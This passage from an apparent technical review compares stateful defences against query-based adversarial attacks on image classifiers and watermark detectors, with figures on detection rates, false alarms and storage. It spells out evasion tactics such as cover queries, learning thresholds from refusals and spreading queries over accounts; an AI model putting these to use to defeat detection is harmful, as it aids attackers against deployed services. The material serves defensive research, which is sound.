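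Outside the experiment, blocking an account and returning random answers have different drawbacks. A blocked attacker knows that she needs a new account, and if she can carry on from where she stopped, about ten accounts would cover the 9,615 queries for Wine Quality. Random answers waste her time, at least until she repeats an old query and gets a different answer. But they are much worse for an honest customer flagged by mistake, who can complain about a block but may act on random answers without realising they are random.

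### Cover queries

An attacker who knows about the ratio can lower it by sending cover queries, which are harmless inputs meant to fall outside the margins. If they all did, she would need only about four for each attack query, since one query inside a margin and four outside give a ratio of 0.25.

Quiring and colleagues let the attacker send 40 cover queries for each attack query, with random values for every feature. The attacker then recovered the whole tree for Iris and roughly half of the trees for Carseats and Orange Juice, but the cover queries did not help on College or Wine Quality. The Iris result contradicts the paper's statement that the attacker still can't extract a whole tree. On Wine Quality, the attacker sent 37,406 queries, but only about 912 were attack queries, slightly fewer than the attacker had managed without cover.

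Random values failed because the defence averages over leaves. The attacker must keep the ratio low in nearly every leaf, including small ones that random inputs seldom reach, and she doesn't know where the leaves are until she has done much of the attack. Real data avoid this problem because they are spread over the leaves much as honest queries are. With 10% of the training data and 40 cover queries per attack query, she recovered 43% of the Wine Quality tree, and with 20% she recovered 91%. With half the data, she recovered the whole tree using only five cover queries per attack query, which is close to the theoretical minimum.

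The defence therefore relied on the attacker not knowing what ordinary inputs look like. That may be a fair assumption for a company's private records, but it is a poor one for an image classifier, because anyone can download thousands of ordinary photographs. The knife seller can use pictures from other people's listings.

### The boundary count on deep networks

The distance from an input to the nearest threshold is easy to calculate in a decision tree but not in a neural network, so a defender of a neural network needs a substitute. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a 2022 method called Boundary Detection, which treats a picture as close to the boundary if its two highest class probabilities are nearly equal. It counts such pictures for each account and flags accounts with too many. The service can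 do this even if it returns only labels, because it has the probabilities internally.

Label-only attacks still send many queries near the decision boundary for Boundary Detection to count. So do some score-based attacks, including *GSBAK* (2025), which estimates gradients on the boundary itself.

Lee and colleagues did not test Boundary Detection, but they argue that it may detect an attack too late, because an attacker whose queries are near the boundary is already close to success and could finish from another account or with a substitute model. This is a strong objection for most score-based attacks, which come near the boundary only at the end.

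Checking for queries near the boundary can catch a label-only attack before it succeeds. HopSkipJump reaches the boundary in its first binary search, when the misclassified picture may still look nothing like the original, and needs hundreds or thousands more queries to make the two look alike. The attacker can't avoid the boundary, but she can spread her queries over more accounts or, if the service measures the share of borderline pictures rather than their number, add ordinary pictures to lower that share.

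Lee and colleagues' own method groups similar queries, then checks whether the score of the original class is correlated from one query to the next. The scores should be correlated during an attack, because each query depends on earlier answers. In a calibration test with sequences of 15 queries, the correlation check caught every attack and wrongly flagged 2% of honest sequences. The correlation appears well before the image gets near the boundary. With grouping included, however, the method took an average of 45 queries to identify an attack on ImageNet, and half of DPAttack's successful runs finish within 39 queries.

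The full method flagged none of 300 honest ImageNet sequences, 100 of which were successive stills from a camera. Some camera footage will be harder to tell from an attack, such as film of a sunset, whose scores would probably drift steadily. Lee and colleagues tested adaptive attacks only against the grouping stage, so it remains unclear how well the score test would detect an attacker who reorders her queries. HopSkipJump's probes within a round don't depend on one another, so she could shuffle them freely.

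### Following the changes between queries

*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) reports that HopSkipJump spends about 96% of its queries on estimating the boundary's direction and 4% on binary search. In an attack of 5,000 queries, that 4% is still about 200 line-search queries, and three can be enough for the line test. Newer ray searches make fewer queries on each line. *ADBA* (2024) reports that its attack needs four queries on average to tell which of two directions is better, or two on each line.

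Park and colleagues therefore look at the step from each query to the next. If three consecutive queries are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, they calculate the cosine of the angle between the two steps:

cos ∠(*x*₂ − *x*₁, *x*₃ − *x*₂)

In a binary search, all the steps lie along one line, so the cosine is 1 if the attacker continues in the same direction and −1 if she turns back. The cosine therefore includes a simple line test, but it also picks up a pattern in the other 96% of HopSkipJump. There the queries are one picture plus random patterns *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, and the picture cancels, leaving steps of *u*₂ − *u*₁ and *u*₃ − *u*₂. Random patterns with 150,000 values are almost exactly at right angles to one another and almost equal in length. If that length is 1, each step has length √2, the inner product of the steps is −1, and the cosine is

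−1 / (√2 · √2) = −0.5

The score-based attack NES adds and subtracts each random pattern, which by the same reasoning gives a cosine of −0.71. The cosine for three unrelated photographs of equal contrast would also average around −0.5. But photographs vary in contrast and often resemble one another a little, so their cosines are widely scattered, while an attack's cosines form sharp peaks. Park and colleagues' defence, Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection (GWAD), makes a histogram of the last 256 cosines and uses a small neural network to tell whether it comes from an attack.

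On CIFAR-10, GWAD detected at least 99.5% of the queries from each of the six attacks it was trained on, and all of the queries from SurFree and one other attack, neither of which it had seen in training. Blacklight, a defence that searches for similar queries, detected only 24% of the queries from Boundary Attack. On unrelated images, GWAD's false-positive rate per query was low, at 0.03% for shuffled ImageNet photographs and 1.3% for aerial infrared images. The rate rose to 18% on successive film frames of people's heads, which was lower than Blacklight's 25% but far too high for a service that screens video.

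Park and colleagues report that GWAD almost completely stopped OARS, an attack designed to evade similarity searches. Three versions of OARS never succeeded, and the fourth succeeded 5% of the time. However, this doesn't test GWAD against an attacker who knows how GWAD works. OARS makes queries less alike by using larger random patterns, but if the patterns are still equal in length, the cosines that GWAD measures don't change.

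Cover queries, which are unrelated photographs sent between attack queries, are a better test. If the attacker sends one after each attack query, each step away from her picture is followed by a step back, so the cosine is close to −1, which is another sharp peak. If she sends two, at least two photographs separate any two attack queries, and the pattern disappears. The results roughly match this: GWAD detected every attack with up to 1.5 cover queries per attack query, about 80% with two, and almost none with ten.

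Other people's traffic may similarly protect a short attack. Thirty-nine consecutive queries give only 37 cosines, so about six-sevenths of the histogram would still come from earlier queries to the service. The attacks that Park and colleagues ran were much longer. SignOpt, for instance, needed 2,221 queries on average.

GWAD+ adds a filter to GWAD to deal with cover queries. The filter shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, reduces it to its outlines and compares it with the previous 100 queries. It discards pictures that resemble none of them, and GWAD calculates its cosines from the rest. In tests with ten cover queries per attack query, GWAD+ detected more than 99% of the attack.

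But those tests sent ten attack queries in a row, followed by 100 harmless ones, so nearly every attack query had a near copy among the previous 100. If an attacker sent more than 100 unrelated photographs between attack queries, the filter would find no near copy in its memory and would discard the attack queries along with the photographs. An attack of 39 queries would then take about 3,900 queries in total, which would cost about $4 at $1 per thousand. The service could prevent this by giving the filter a longer memory, but the filter would then have to recognise a near copy among many more stored queries.

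## Comparing each query with earlier ones

All the evasion attacks described so far send near copies of one picture, whether or not they search along lines. A stateful defence can therefore ignore how an attacker searches and check only whether each new query closely resembles earlier ones.

### A separate record for each account

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed what they believed was the first defence against adversarial examples to compare each query with earlier ones. The service saves each customer's queries for a limited time. When a new picture arrives, the service finds that customer's 50 most similar saved pictures and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the service closes the account.

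Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would be easy to evade, because a slight shift or rotation changes most pixel values. Chen, Carlini and Wagner instead trained a small neural network, an encoder *E*, to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers, and they measured the distance between lists. Each training step used a picture *xᵢ*, an altered version of it *x_p* (rotated or brightened, for example), and two unrelated pictures *xⱼ* and *xₙ*. The training reduced

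‖*E*(*xᵢ*) − *E*(*x_p*)‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*E*(*xⱼ*) − *E*(*xₙ*)‖²)

The first term brings the two versions of the same picture together. The second pushes unrelated pictures apart until they are at least *m* = √10 from each other. Chen, Carlini and Wagner then set the threshold so that the service would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if someone sent them all in random order.

They measured the defence by how many accounts an attacker needs to succeed. Each detection closes an account, so this equals the number of detections before she succeeds. She can open new accounts, but each one requires something such as a phone number or a valid credit card. They ran two label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, both aimed at a particular wrong label. Both always succeeded eventually, but a label-only version of NES triggered 6,377 detections over 325,200 queries, and Boundary Attack triggered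 288 over 14,720.

Those are about as many detections as the defence could have produced. It clears the record after each detection and needs 50 saved queries before it can flag another, so it can flag at most one query in every 51, and both counts almost exactly match that limit. The defence therefore works only if the attack is long. DPAttack's median successful run took 39 queries, so it would usually finish before the record held 50 pictures.

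An attacker who knows about the defence can disguise her queries, a technique Chen, Carlini and Wagner call query blinding. She alters each picture so that it looks less like the earlier ones but should still get the same label. Their most effective version, which used a neural network to alter the pictures, succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average. When they replaced the defence's encoder with plain pixel distance, the same attack triggered only 12, so the encoder made the attacker use about eight times as many accounts.

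They also estimated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid detection, assuming she somehow knew when her next query would trigger it. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, she could wait for the record to expire 97 times, which would take more than a year. If it kept each customer's last 10,000 queries, she could push the old ones out with harmless pictures. That would take about 970,000 queries and cost about $1,500 at $1.50 per thousand, compared with about $20 for an attack on an undefended service. Both estimates are proportional to the number of detections, so an attack that finishes before the first detection needs neither the waiting nor the extra queries.

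### One record for all accounts

An attacker with several accounts who loses one can continue the attack from another. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by comparing each query with earlier queries from all accounts. The record of queries may hold millions of pictures, so the comparison has to be very fast.

Blacklight reduces each picture to a short fingerprint. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 255. Blacklight rounds them in steps of 50, which leaves six levels and removes most very small changes. It puts the values in a single row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 overlapping segments. A one-way hash function turns each segment, together with a secret random value called a salt, into a code. Identical segments get the same code, but changing a single value in a segment gives a completely different code. Blacklight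 keeps the 50 highest codes as the fingerprint and flags the picture if more than 25 of them match codes in any one stored fingerprint.

Changing one rounded value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 segments, so near copies usually keep most of their codes. Li, Shan and colleagues proved that if *D* of the *N* segments differ between two pictures, the chance that Blacklight flags the pair is at most

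Σ C(*N* − *D*, *k*) · C(*D*, 50 − *k*) / C(*N*, 50), summed over *k* from 26 to 50

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* items from *a*. The bound is about 99.8% when 30% of the segments differ and about 0.1% when 70% differ. In their experiments, the actual rate was close to the bound.

If all accounts share one record of queries, an attacker who opens a new account still has her queries compared with her earlier ones, and the service doesn't need to know who sent them. Blacklight refuses the flagged query instead of closing the account, so an honest customer flagged by mistake loses one answer.

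Li, Shan and colleagues compared the two defences on CIFAR-10, using attackers who carried on after each detection. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's defence flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries, and between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded. Blacklight flagged between 69% and 99.6% of queries, and no attack succeeded. The comparison favoured Blacklight, because Chen, Carlini and Wagner's defence clears its record after each detection and so can't flag more than one query in 51, or about 2%. But it fairly represents what happens when accounts are cheap.

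In its original test, on four sets of images, Blacklight detected every run of five kinds of attack, usually within seven queries, and no attacker succeeded within 100,000 queries. Later tests were less favourable, even with ordinary attacks. Blacklight flagged 94.9% of Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet in the original test, but only 3% when Li, Zhang and colleagues tested it for *Query Provenance Analysis*. This may be partly because the attacker needed a particular wrong label in the first test, while any wrong label was enough in the second.

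### Refusals as a second oracle

When a service refuses queries that are too similar to earlier ones, an attacker learns from each refusal or answer whether her query was different enough. The defence therefore acts as a second oracle, which she can use to find out how different her queries need to be. She can then make them only that different, so that they remain useful for the attack.

An attack published in 2023, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), does this. Park and colleagues later used it to test GWAD. OARS is added to existing attacks, and Li, Zhang and colleagues combined it with six of them to test Blacklight, PIHA and their own defence, Query Provenance Analysis (QPA). PIHA, also from 2023, compares hashes as Blacklight does, but it first blurs the picture and records local patterns of light and dark. Small changes disturb these patterns less than they disturb Blacklight's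 segments. The table gives average success rates for 100 pictures per attack.

| Images | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60% | not tested | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 85% | 8% |
| ImageNet | 69% | 85% | 0% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 90% | 93% | 3% |

Overall, the attacks succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. Part of this gap arises because only Blacklight's average includes the digits. On the other three sets of images, Blacklight's average was 83.5%. When the attackers disguised their queries without learning from refusals, they succeeded less than 8% of the time against either defence, so the refusals probably provided a lot of useful information.

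Chen, Carlini and Wagner foresaw a slower version of this problem in 2019. Closing an account also reveals something about the threshold, but they calculated that an efficient attacker would learn only about 5.6 bits per account, and they expected her to need thousands of accounts. Li, Shan and colleagues designed Blacklight to refuse queries instead of closing accounts. This made the defence less dependent on accounts, but it also lets the attacker get this information much more easily, because every query can reveal up to one bit and she keeps her account.

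Delaying bans is one way to reveal less. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggested closing a flagged account only when its number of queries reaches the next power of two. If no customer can send more than 2²⁰ queries, or about a million, a ban can come at only 21 different points, so it reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. But the attacker may get twice as many queries from each account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also suggested a finer schedule, in which each possible closing point is 10% more queries than the last. This gives the attacker at most 10% more queries per account and reduces the number of accounts she needs only from 97 to 88, but each ban can reveal up to 6.7 bits.

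A delay helps only if the attacker still needs many more queries when the service detects her, so it does little against an attack as short as DPAttack. A service with a shared record could hide its refusals by returning false labels instead. Li, Shan and colleagues considered and rejected this, partly because the service would have to make sure none of its false answers helped the attacker.

### Judging a whole group of queries

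Blacklight and PIHA compare a new query with one earlier query at a time, so an attacker can avoid detection by keeping every pair different enough. QPA adds up the weaker similarities across an entire attack. The service starts with a graph of about 1,000 benign pictures, each a separate point. It adds each new query as a point and links it to the most similar earlier query, weighting the link by the share of hashes the two pictures have in common. If the similarity is below a minimum, which Li, Zhang and colleagues set at the 90th percentile for the benign pictures, the service leaves the new point unlinked.

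The service scores each connected group by adding the weights of its links. Suppose an attacker keeps every similarity down to 0.3, below Blacklight's threshold of 0.5. After 100 queries, her group has 99 links and a score of 29.7. Two almost identical photographs from an honest customer form a group with a score of at most 1. Averaging the weights instead would make the honest pair look more suspicious than the attack.

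The service then uses Grubbs's test, a standard statistical test for outliers, to find groups with unusually high scores. The test measures how many standard deviations the highest score lies above the average, and the service repeats it until it finds no more outliers. Finally, a graph neural network examines the shape of each suspicious group. Attack queries tend to form the "spread" and "advance" pattern, while honest queries link up more haphazardly. In tests with HopSkipJump, removing this last step raised the share of honest queries wrongly flagged from 0% to 5.3%.

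Against OARS, QPA reduced the average attack success rate to 4.08%. In streams where 1% of the queries came from ordinary attacks, it flagged 96% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the honest ones. Its worst results against OARS were on CIFAR-10, where Square Attack succeeded on 20% of pictures and another attack, QEBA, on 18%. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks can fool the model on some pictures within ten queries. QPA only examines groups of more than 15 queries, and in their tests it needed an average of 20 queries to detect an attack.

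The attacker in these tests could see every refusal, so the low success rates are good evidence that QPA reveals less than a simple threshold does. However, OARS works by finding a similarity threshold for pairs of pictures, whereas QPA's decision depends on the size and shape of a group of queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that it is impractical to evade QPA by waiting for the service to clear its records or by making larger changes between queries. They did not test an attack designed to make a group of queries look legitimate, so 4.08% may be well below what a fully informed attacker could achieve.

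### Secret hashing and the order of the scores

Fast comparisons have another weakness besides what their refusals reveal. A fingerprint only approximates how alike two pictures are, so two near copies can have very different fingerprints. Lee and colleagues used this mismatch to evade Blacklight with a simple attack that needed little probing. An attacker who knows how the fingerprint works may therefore need to learn little from refusals.

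Their own defence makes the fingerprint less predictable. It adds a secret offset to the pixel values before rounding them in steps of 80, and occasionally rounds a value up at random. It then compares randomly chosen segments of each picture with segments from earlier ones. On ImageNet, it uses 75 segments of 50 values and counts a picture as similar if more than seven match. This low threshold flags many pictures that aren't part of an attack, so a second stage checks whether the scores for the original class are correlated from one query to the next, as they usually are during an attack.

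Random rounding changes about 0.5 values per segment on average, so roughly 60% of segments are unchanged. The same picture may therefore get a different verdict each time, but any repeats an attacker sends to average out this randomness are also near copies.

Lee and colleagues report an average true-positive rate of 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their average false-positive rate was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, where it reached 0.09 for Boundary Attack. For this test, they define the false-positive rate as the share of flagged queries that were honest, so it isn't comparable with QPA's 0.04%, which is a share of all honest queries. Their rate also depends on how common attacks are. If attacks were ten times rarer and the service flagged honest queries as often as before, the ImageNet average would rise from 6% to about 39%.

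Lee and colleagues also tested the first stage against OARS, using 20 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But their version of OARS also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% for HopSkipJump and 98% for Boundary Attack. The networks and query budgets differed, but Lee and colleagues may also have used a weaker attack. Their defence still stopped every attack when they turned off the secret offset and random rounding, so the test doesn't show how much those two features added.

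### A short attack against Blacklight

Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack and six other label-only attacks on a vision transformer protected by Blacklight, with a limit of 100 queries. Blacklight detected five of the other attacks every time and the sixth 95% of the time, and none of the six succeeded on more than 5% of images. It detected about 77% of ordinary DPAttack runs, but 22% to 24.5% of runs still succeeded, some probably because they finished before Blacklight had seen two sufficiently similar queries.

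Liu and colleagues then adapted DPAttack to evade Blacklight. Two versions succeeded on 41% and 43% of pictures, and Blacklight never detected either. The attacks therefore didn't rely on refusals, so hiding or delaying the service's response would have made no difference.

They didn't test the newer defences. The more successful version needed a median of 26 queries per success, while QPA detects an attack after 20 queries on average. QPA might therefore catch many runs in time, provided its fingerprints can still be used to match the disguised pictures as near copies. Lee and colleagues' defence, which needs about 45 queries, would usually be too late.

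### False alarms

Suppose a service receives a million legitimate queries a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per query, it wrongly flags 1,000 of them. At QPA's rate of 0.04%, it flags 400. The harm to customers depends on how the service responds. If it refuses only the flagged queries, 400 uploads fail at QPA's rate, and the customers can try other photographs. If it closes the account after each flag, as many as 1,000 customers could lose their accounts in one day at the 0.1% rate.

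Even at this low rate, most flags may be false. If the day's traffic also includes 100 attack queries and QPA flags 96 of them, only 96 of its 496 flags are correct, or about 19%. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests, 98% of flags were correct on average, because one query in every 100 came from an attack. A low false-alarm rate therefore justifies refusing a query but may not justify accusing a customer.

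Video causes many more false alarms, because successive frames are often almost identical. Li, Zhang and colleagues sent the frames of 100 randomly chosen YouTube videos of faces to each defence and repeated the test ten times. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of frames, PIHA 23.66% and QPA 0.23%. QPA flags fewer because changes in angle and lighting split a video's frames into several scattered clusters, while an attack's queries form one dense cluster.

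A service can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but it will then miss more attacks. In Lee and colleagues' test with sequences of 50 queries, Blacklight's standard settings flagged all 100 attacks on ImageNet but also wrongly flagged 96 of 100 sequences of camera stills. After they tuned it for overall accuracy, it flagged none of the stills but only 41 of the attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) derives a general version of this trade-off, in which a lower false-positive rate also lowers the highest detection rate a defence can reach. Larger changes between queries lower the detection rate too. When Blacklight's designers allowed distortions of 0.2, four times their usual limit, it detected only 40% of Boundary Attack runs on CIFAR-10. Requiring 15 matching codes instead of 25 raised this to 95%, but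 also raised the false-positive rate from 0.0% to 0.74%.

A shared record may also produce more false alarms as it grows. If any two pictures from honest customers have the same small chance of matching, a record with 100 times as many pictures will produce roughly 100 times as many false alarms per query. Customers may also send the same picture. If several sellers list the same kitchen knife with the manufacturer's photograph, Blacklight will accept the first upload and refuse the rest. A marketplace could keep a list of approved photographs, but it would have to make sure an attacker's near copies didn't count as approved.

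What counts as similar also depends on the kind of data. *MalProtect* (2023) reports that attackers succeeded at least 60% of the time against earlier stateful defences in most of its tests on malware detectors. It reports a highest success rate of about 18% against its own defence, which was designed for malware.

### Storage and privacy

The records are small. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's encoder produces 512 bytes per picture, as 256 numbers of two bytes each. They calculated that the records of a customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost the service $0.14 a month to store at the prices of the time. A Blacklight fingerprint has 50 codes of 32 bytes, so a million pictures need about 1.6 gigabytes. Lee and colleagues' defence needed less than 30 megabytes in their tests, partly because it stores segments in a Bloom filter, a compact table that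 can check whether an item has probably appeared before without storing the item.

Speed is more of a constraint because the service has to search the record before it answers. QPA keeps only the 20 most suspicious groups in memory and moves the rest to disk. It averaged 14.5 milliseconds per ImageNet query and answered up to 11 times faster than Blacklight.

Blacklight and QPA also clear their records periodically, for instance daily, so an attacker can pause when the service refuses a query and resume after the next reset. Li, Shan and colleagues found that the fastest attack they tested against Blacklight would need 1,125 queries and 1,092 resets, or about three years at one reset a day. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated 333 days for an attack on QPA, assuming it needs 6,721 queries on average and can make about 20 a day before being detected. At the same rates, a 39-query attack would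 take about 38 days against Blacklight and two days against QPA. Keeping records for longer would slow these attacks down, but it would also take more storage and give the service more old pictures to match by mistake.

It would also increase the risk to customers' privacy. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warn against keeping customers' pictures for longer than necessary, and their defence needs to keep only the encoded versions. Blacklight stores only hashes and changes the salt at each reset, so someone who stole the record without the salt would learn very little. But the service has the salt, so until the next reset it can still check whether anyone has sent a particular picture.

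A record shared across accounts can also reveal what other customers have sent. If a service refuses a picture that a customer has never sent before, she can infer that someone else has recently sent a near copy. On a service that reads medical scans, a refusal could reveal that a particular patient's scan has already been submitted. A seller could also block a rival's listing by uploading the rival's photograph first. Separate records for each account avoid both problems, and according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), most deployed defences against model extraction still examine one account at a time. But an attacker can then get an empty record by opening a new account.

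A defence that judges each query alone needs no record of earlier queries. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes one for systems that detect intrusions into energy networks. It estimates how likely each query would be in real traffic and rejects the unlikely ones, so spreading queries across many accounts doesn't help the attacker. But it is designed to stop attackers who have no real data and try to copy the model with artificial queries. A slightly altered photograph of a knife, by contrast, still looks ordinary, and is suspicious mainly because the service has already received dozens of nearly identical ones.

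## Hardening the model, and attacks that need few or no queries

Stateful defences do not change the model, and they work only if the attacker sends related queries. A designer can also change how the model makes its decision. Watermark designers mostly tried to make the decision boundary hard to measure, while machine-learning researchers have mostly tried to move it further from ordinary pictures.

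### Jagged boundaries

The sensitivity attack works because *N* points are enough to determine a flat boundary in *N* dimensions. In *Secure Detection of Public Watermarks with Fractal Decision Boundaries*, Mansour and Tewfik pointed out that using a quadratic formula for the detector only raises the number of points needed to at least *N*², or about 4.3 billion for a 256 by 256 image. They proposed a fractal boundary, which has detail at every scale and follows no such formula.

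In Mansour and Tewfik's practical version, the detector splits the image's values at random into two halves and calculates a correlation for each. An unmarked image gives a pair of correlations near (0, 0), and a marked one gives a pair near (1, 1). An ordinary detector would separate the two with a straight line. Mansour and Tewfik replace that line with a zigzag, then replace each segment of the zigzag with a smaller copy of the same shape, and so on. To classify a point near the resulting curve, the detector draws lines from it to (0, 0) and (1, 1) and chooses the point whose line does not cross the curve. The curve is secret, but the detector's answers are deterministic.

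The zigzags disrupt the ordinary sensitivity attack, because a tiny change to one pixel reveals only the slope of the nearest zigzag. But an attacker can remove the mark without knowing the zigzags, because they all lie within a strip around the old line, and the detector always returns no on the far side. She can find the direction of the strip by making changes much larger than the zigzags, or by averaging the answers for many nearby images, as she would with a random detector. She then moves the image all the way across the strip.

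This forces the attacker to distort the image more. In Mansour and Tewfik's example, the point (1, 1) is 0.71 from the straight line. If the curve strays from the line by at most 0.25, the attacker has to move 0.96 to be sure of a negative result. Moving this extra 35% lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio by 2.6 decibels. Larger zigzags would increase the distortion from both the attack and the marking. Mansour and Tewfik say that the curve must stray far enough to make the original line a poor approximation, but not so far that marking an image distorts it too much.

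Snake traps, which have a narrower purpose, come from Broken Arrows, the watermark that Furon and Bas designed for the second BOWS contest. Its detector counts an image as marked if the image, seen as a vector, points in nearly the same direction as one of several secret patterns, so each detection region is a cone. *Broken Arrows*, the paper that introduced the scheme, describes "sculpturing and randomizing" the shape of these regions. According to Quiring and colleagues, this includes adding small indents, the snake traps, which are meant to stop random walks along the edge of a region, such as the noise snakes of Craver and colleagues.

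A cone is vulnerable to noise snakes because it gets wider further out, so a snake can keep growing along its surface. If *X* and *Y* are two snakes scaled to length 1, and *θ* is the angle between the cone's axis and its surface, then

⟨*X*, *Y*⟩ ≈ cos² *θ*

because the parts of the two snakes that don't lie along the axis are almost exactly at right angles to each other. For a detector with a threshold of 0.5, the product is about 0.25, and its square root gives the attacker the threshold.

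When a snake runs into an indent, the detector returns no and the attacker has to discard the step, but she may be able to step over a small indent. In two examples Craver and colleagues calculated, the best step was 6% or 16% of the snake's current length, so the steps get longer as the snake grows. Few current attacks walk along the boundary. Ray searches and HopSkipJump find the boundary with binary searches from one side, so a small indent shifts the crossing point only slightly.

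The same applies to any fine jaggedness a designer might add to an image classifier's decision boundary. DPAttack starts in a direction where the boundary is 0.078 away on average, and has to reduce this to the distortion limit of 0.05. To hide that improvement, the jaggedness would have to be nearly 0.03 deep, more than half the limit. The classifier would then often mislabel legitimate images close to the boundary.

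### Rejecting implausible inputs

A one-and-a-half-class detector combines an ordinary two-class detector with a one-class model, which learns only what normal inputs look like. If an input falls outside the normal region, the detector returns a random answer. Battista Biggio and colleagues proposed the idea for classifiers in 2015, and Quiring and colleagues applied it to watermarks. Many watermark attackers query the detector with images that no honest user would send, such as ones that are covered in noise or have blocks of pixels set to a constant value.

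Quiring and colleagues marked 50 greyscale photographs of 128 by 128 pixels with a simple correlation watermark. They made ordinary variations of each photograph by adding or removing noise, compressing the file, and changing the brightness and contrast. Their detector measures the average distance from a new image to its three nearest variations and divides it by the largest possible distance. If the result reaches a threshold, the detector treats the image as implausible. The researchers ran the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack and tested the detector on ordinary variations that they hadn't used to build it.

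| Threshold | Attacks that removed the mark | Honest variations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | All | – |
| 0.31 or 0.46 | 6% | None |
| 0.18 or 0.23 | None | None |
| 0.12 | None | 0.14% |
| 0.03 | None | 2.27% |
| 0.02 | None | 4.47% |

At the two highest thresholds, the attack succeeded on three of the 50 images, probably because it happened to find the boundary inside the normal region. At thresholds from 0.18 to 0.23, the defence stopped every attack without rejecting any honest variations.

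These thresholds would have little effect on the best current attacks. If the largest possible distance is that between an all-black and an all-white picture, a threshold of 0.18 allows a typical change of 46 grey levels per pixel. The Newton attack exceeded this because it searched for the boundary in random directions, where the boundary is far away. DPAttack's first crossing point is only 0.078 from the original on average, and its final picture is within 0.05. A threshold of 0.03 might catch these pictures, but at that setting the detector also rejected 2.27% of honest variations. A service that receives a million honest variations a day would reject 22,700 of them.

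Attacks that start further away would have more trouble. In a direction of random noise, the boundary lies at about 0.36, well outside the normal region at a threshold of 0.18. HopSkipJump usually starts from heavy noise or from a photograph of something else. Such a photograph would fail Quiring and colleagues' test, which checks whether the query is a plausible version of one particular image, although it would pass a test for plausible photographs in general.

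They could ask that question because a watermark owner knows which images she has marked. An image classifier receives new photographs, so its one-class model would have to cover all plausible photographs. A photograph of a knife with a faint pattern added is likely to fall well inside such a large region.

Some current attacks still leave traces that a general test can detect. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell unaltered pictures from adversarial examples by their spatial frequencies. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random unaltered picture, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.96 for Square Attack, whose initial noise adds conspicuous high frequencies, and 0.63 and 0.73 for two versions of SimBA,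 another score-based attack. It was 0.50 for their own attack, ECLIPSE.

ECLIPSE evades the frequency test by blurring its gradient estimate, which removes fine detail, before adding it to the picture. The classifier failed even though Panebianco and colleagues had trained it on ECLIPSE's pictures. A frequency test may also struggle with DPAttack, whose starting noise copies the frequency profile of the photograph. However, ECLIPSE estimates the gradient by changing one colour value of one pixel at a time, so it sends many near copies. These would probably pass a plausibility test, but a stateful defence could easily match them.

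Compressing every upload also removes some adversarial patterns. Panebianco and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered the median confidence in the wrong label by 0.15 for ECLIPSE and by 0.5 for Square Attack, but they compressed the pictures only after the attacks had finished. If a service compressed every query, its answers would reflect the compression, and the attacker would keep only the changes that survived it.

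### Moving the boundary further away

Broken Arrows has held up surprisingly well against CGBA, a recent label-only attack, though probably not because of its snake traps. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compared Broken Arrows with two neural watermark detectors on 200 images, using 2,000 queries per image. The changes needed to remove every mark were nearly 15 decibels larger for Broken Arrows, or more than five times as large per pixel.

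The researchers were surprised, because CGBA is designed for locally flat boundaries and they describe the boundary of Broken Arrows as locally flat. Their explanation is that Broken Arrows pushes each image it marks as far as possible from the boundary, leaving no weak spots close to the marked image. Neural detectors do have weak spots nearby, which give the attack a much better starting point. Even an attacker who knew Broken Arrows' secret key needed changes of about 40 decibels to remove every mark, where a higher figure means a smaller change. White-box attacks on the neural detectors needed changes of around 60 decibels, which are a tenth of the size.

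A classifier's designer can't push customers' photographs away from the boundary, but she can train the model so that the boundary lies further from them. This is called adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters *θ* to reduce the average error *ℓ* on labelled pictures. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst version of each picture within a distortion limit *ε*:

minimise over *θ* the average of max *ℓ*(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

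At each step, the designer attacks her own model to find a damaging change *δ* to a picture, then trains the model to give the altered picture its correct label *y*.

A simple linear model shows why this helps. Suppose a picture has 150,528 values and a margin of 2, and changing any value by one unit changes the margin by 0.001. If the attacker moves every value by 0.05 in the right direction, she lowers the margin by

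150,528 × 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 7.5

which is much more than she needs. She could leave most of the picture alone and still succeed by moving 27% of the values the right way. If adversarial training halves the effect of each value, she has to move 53% of them correctly. If it reduces the effect to a quarter, even a perfect attack lowers the margin by only 1.9, so no change within the limit will work.

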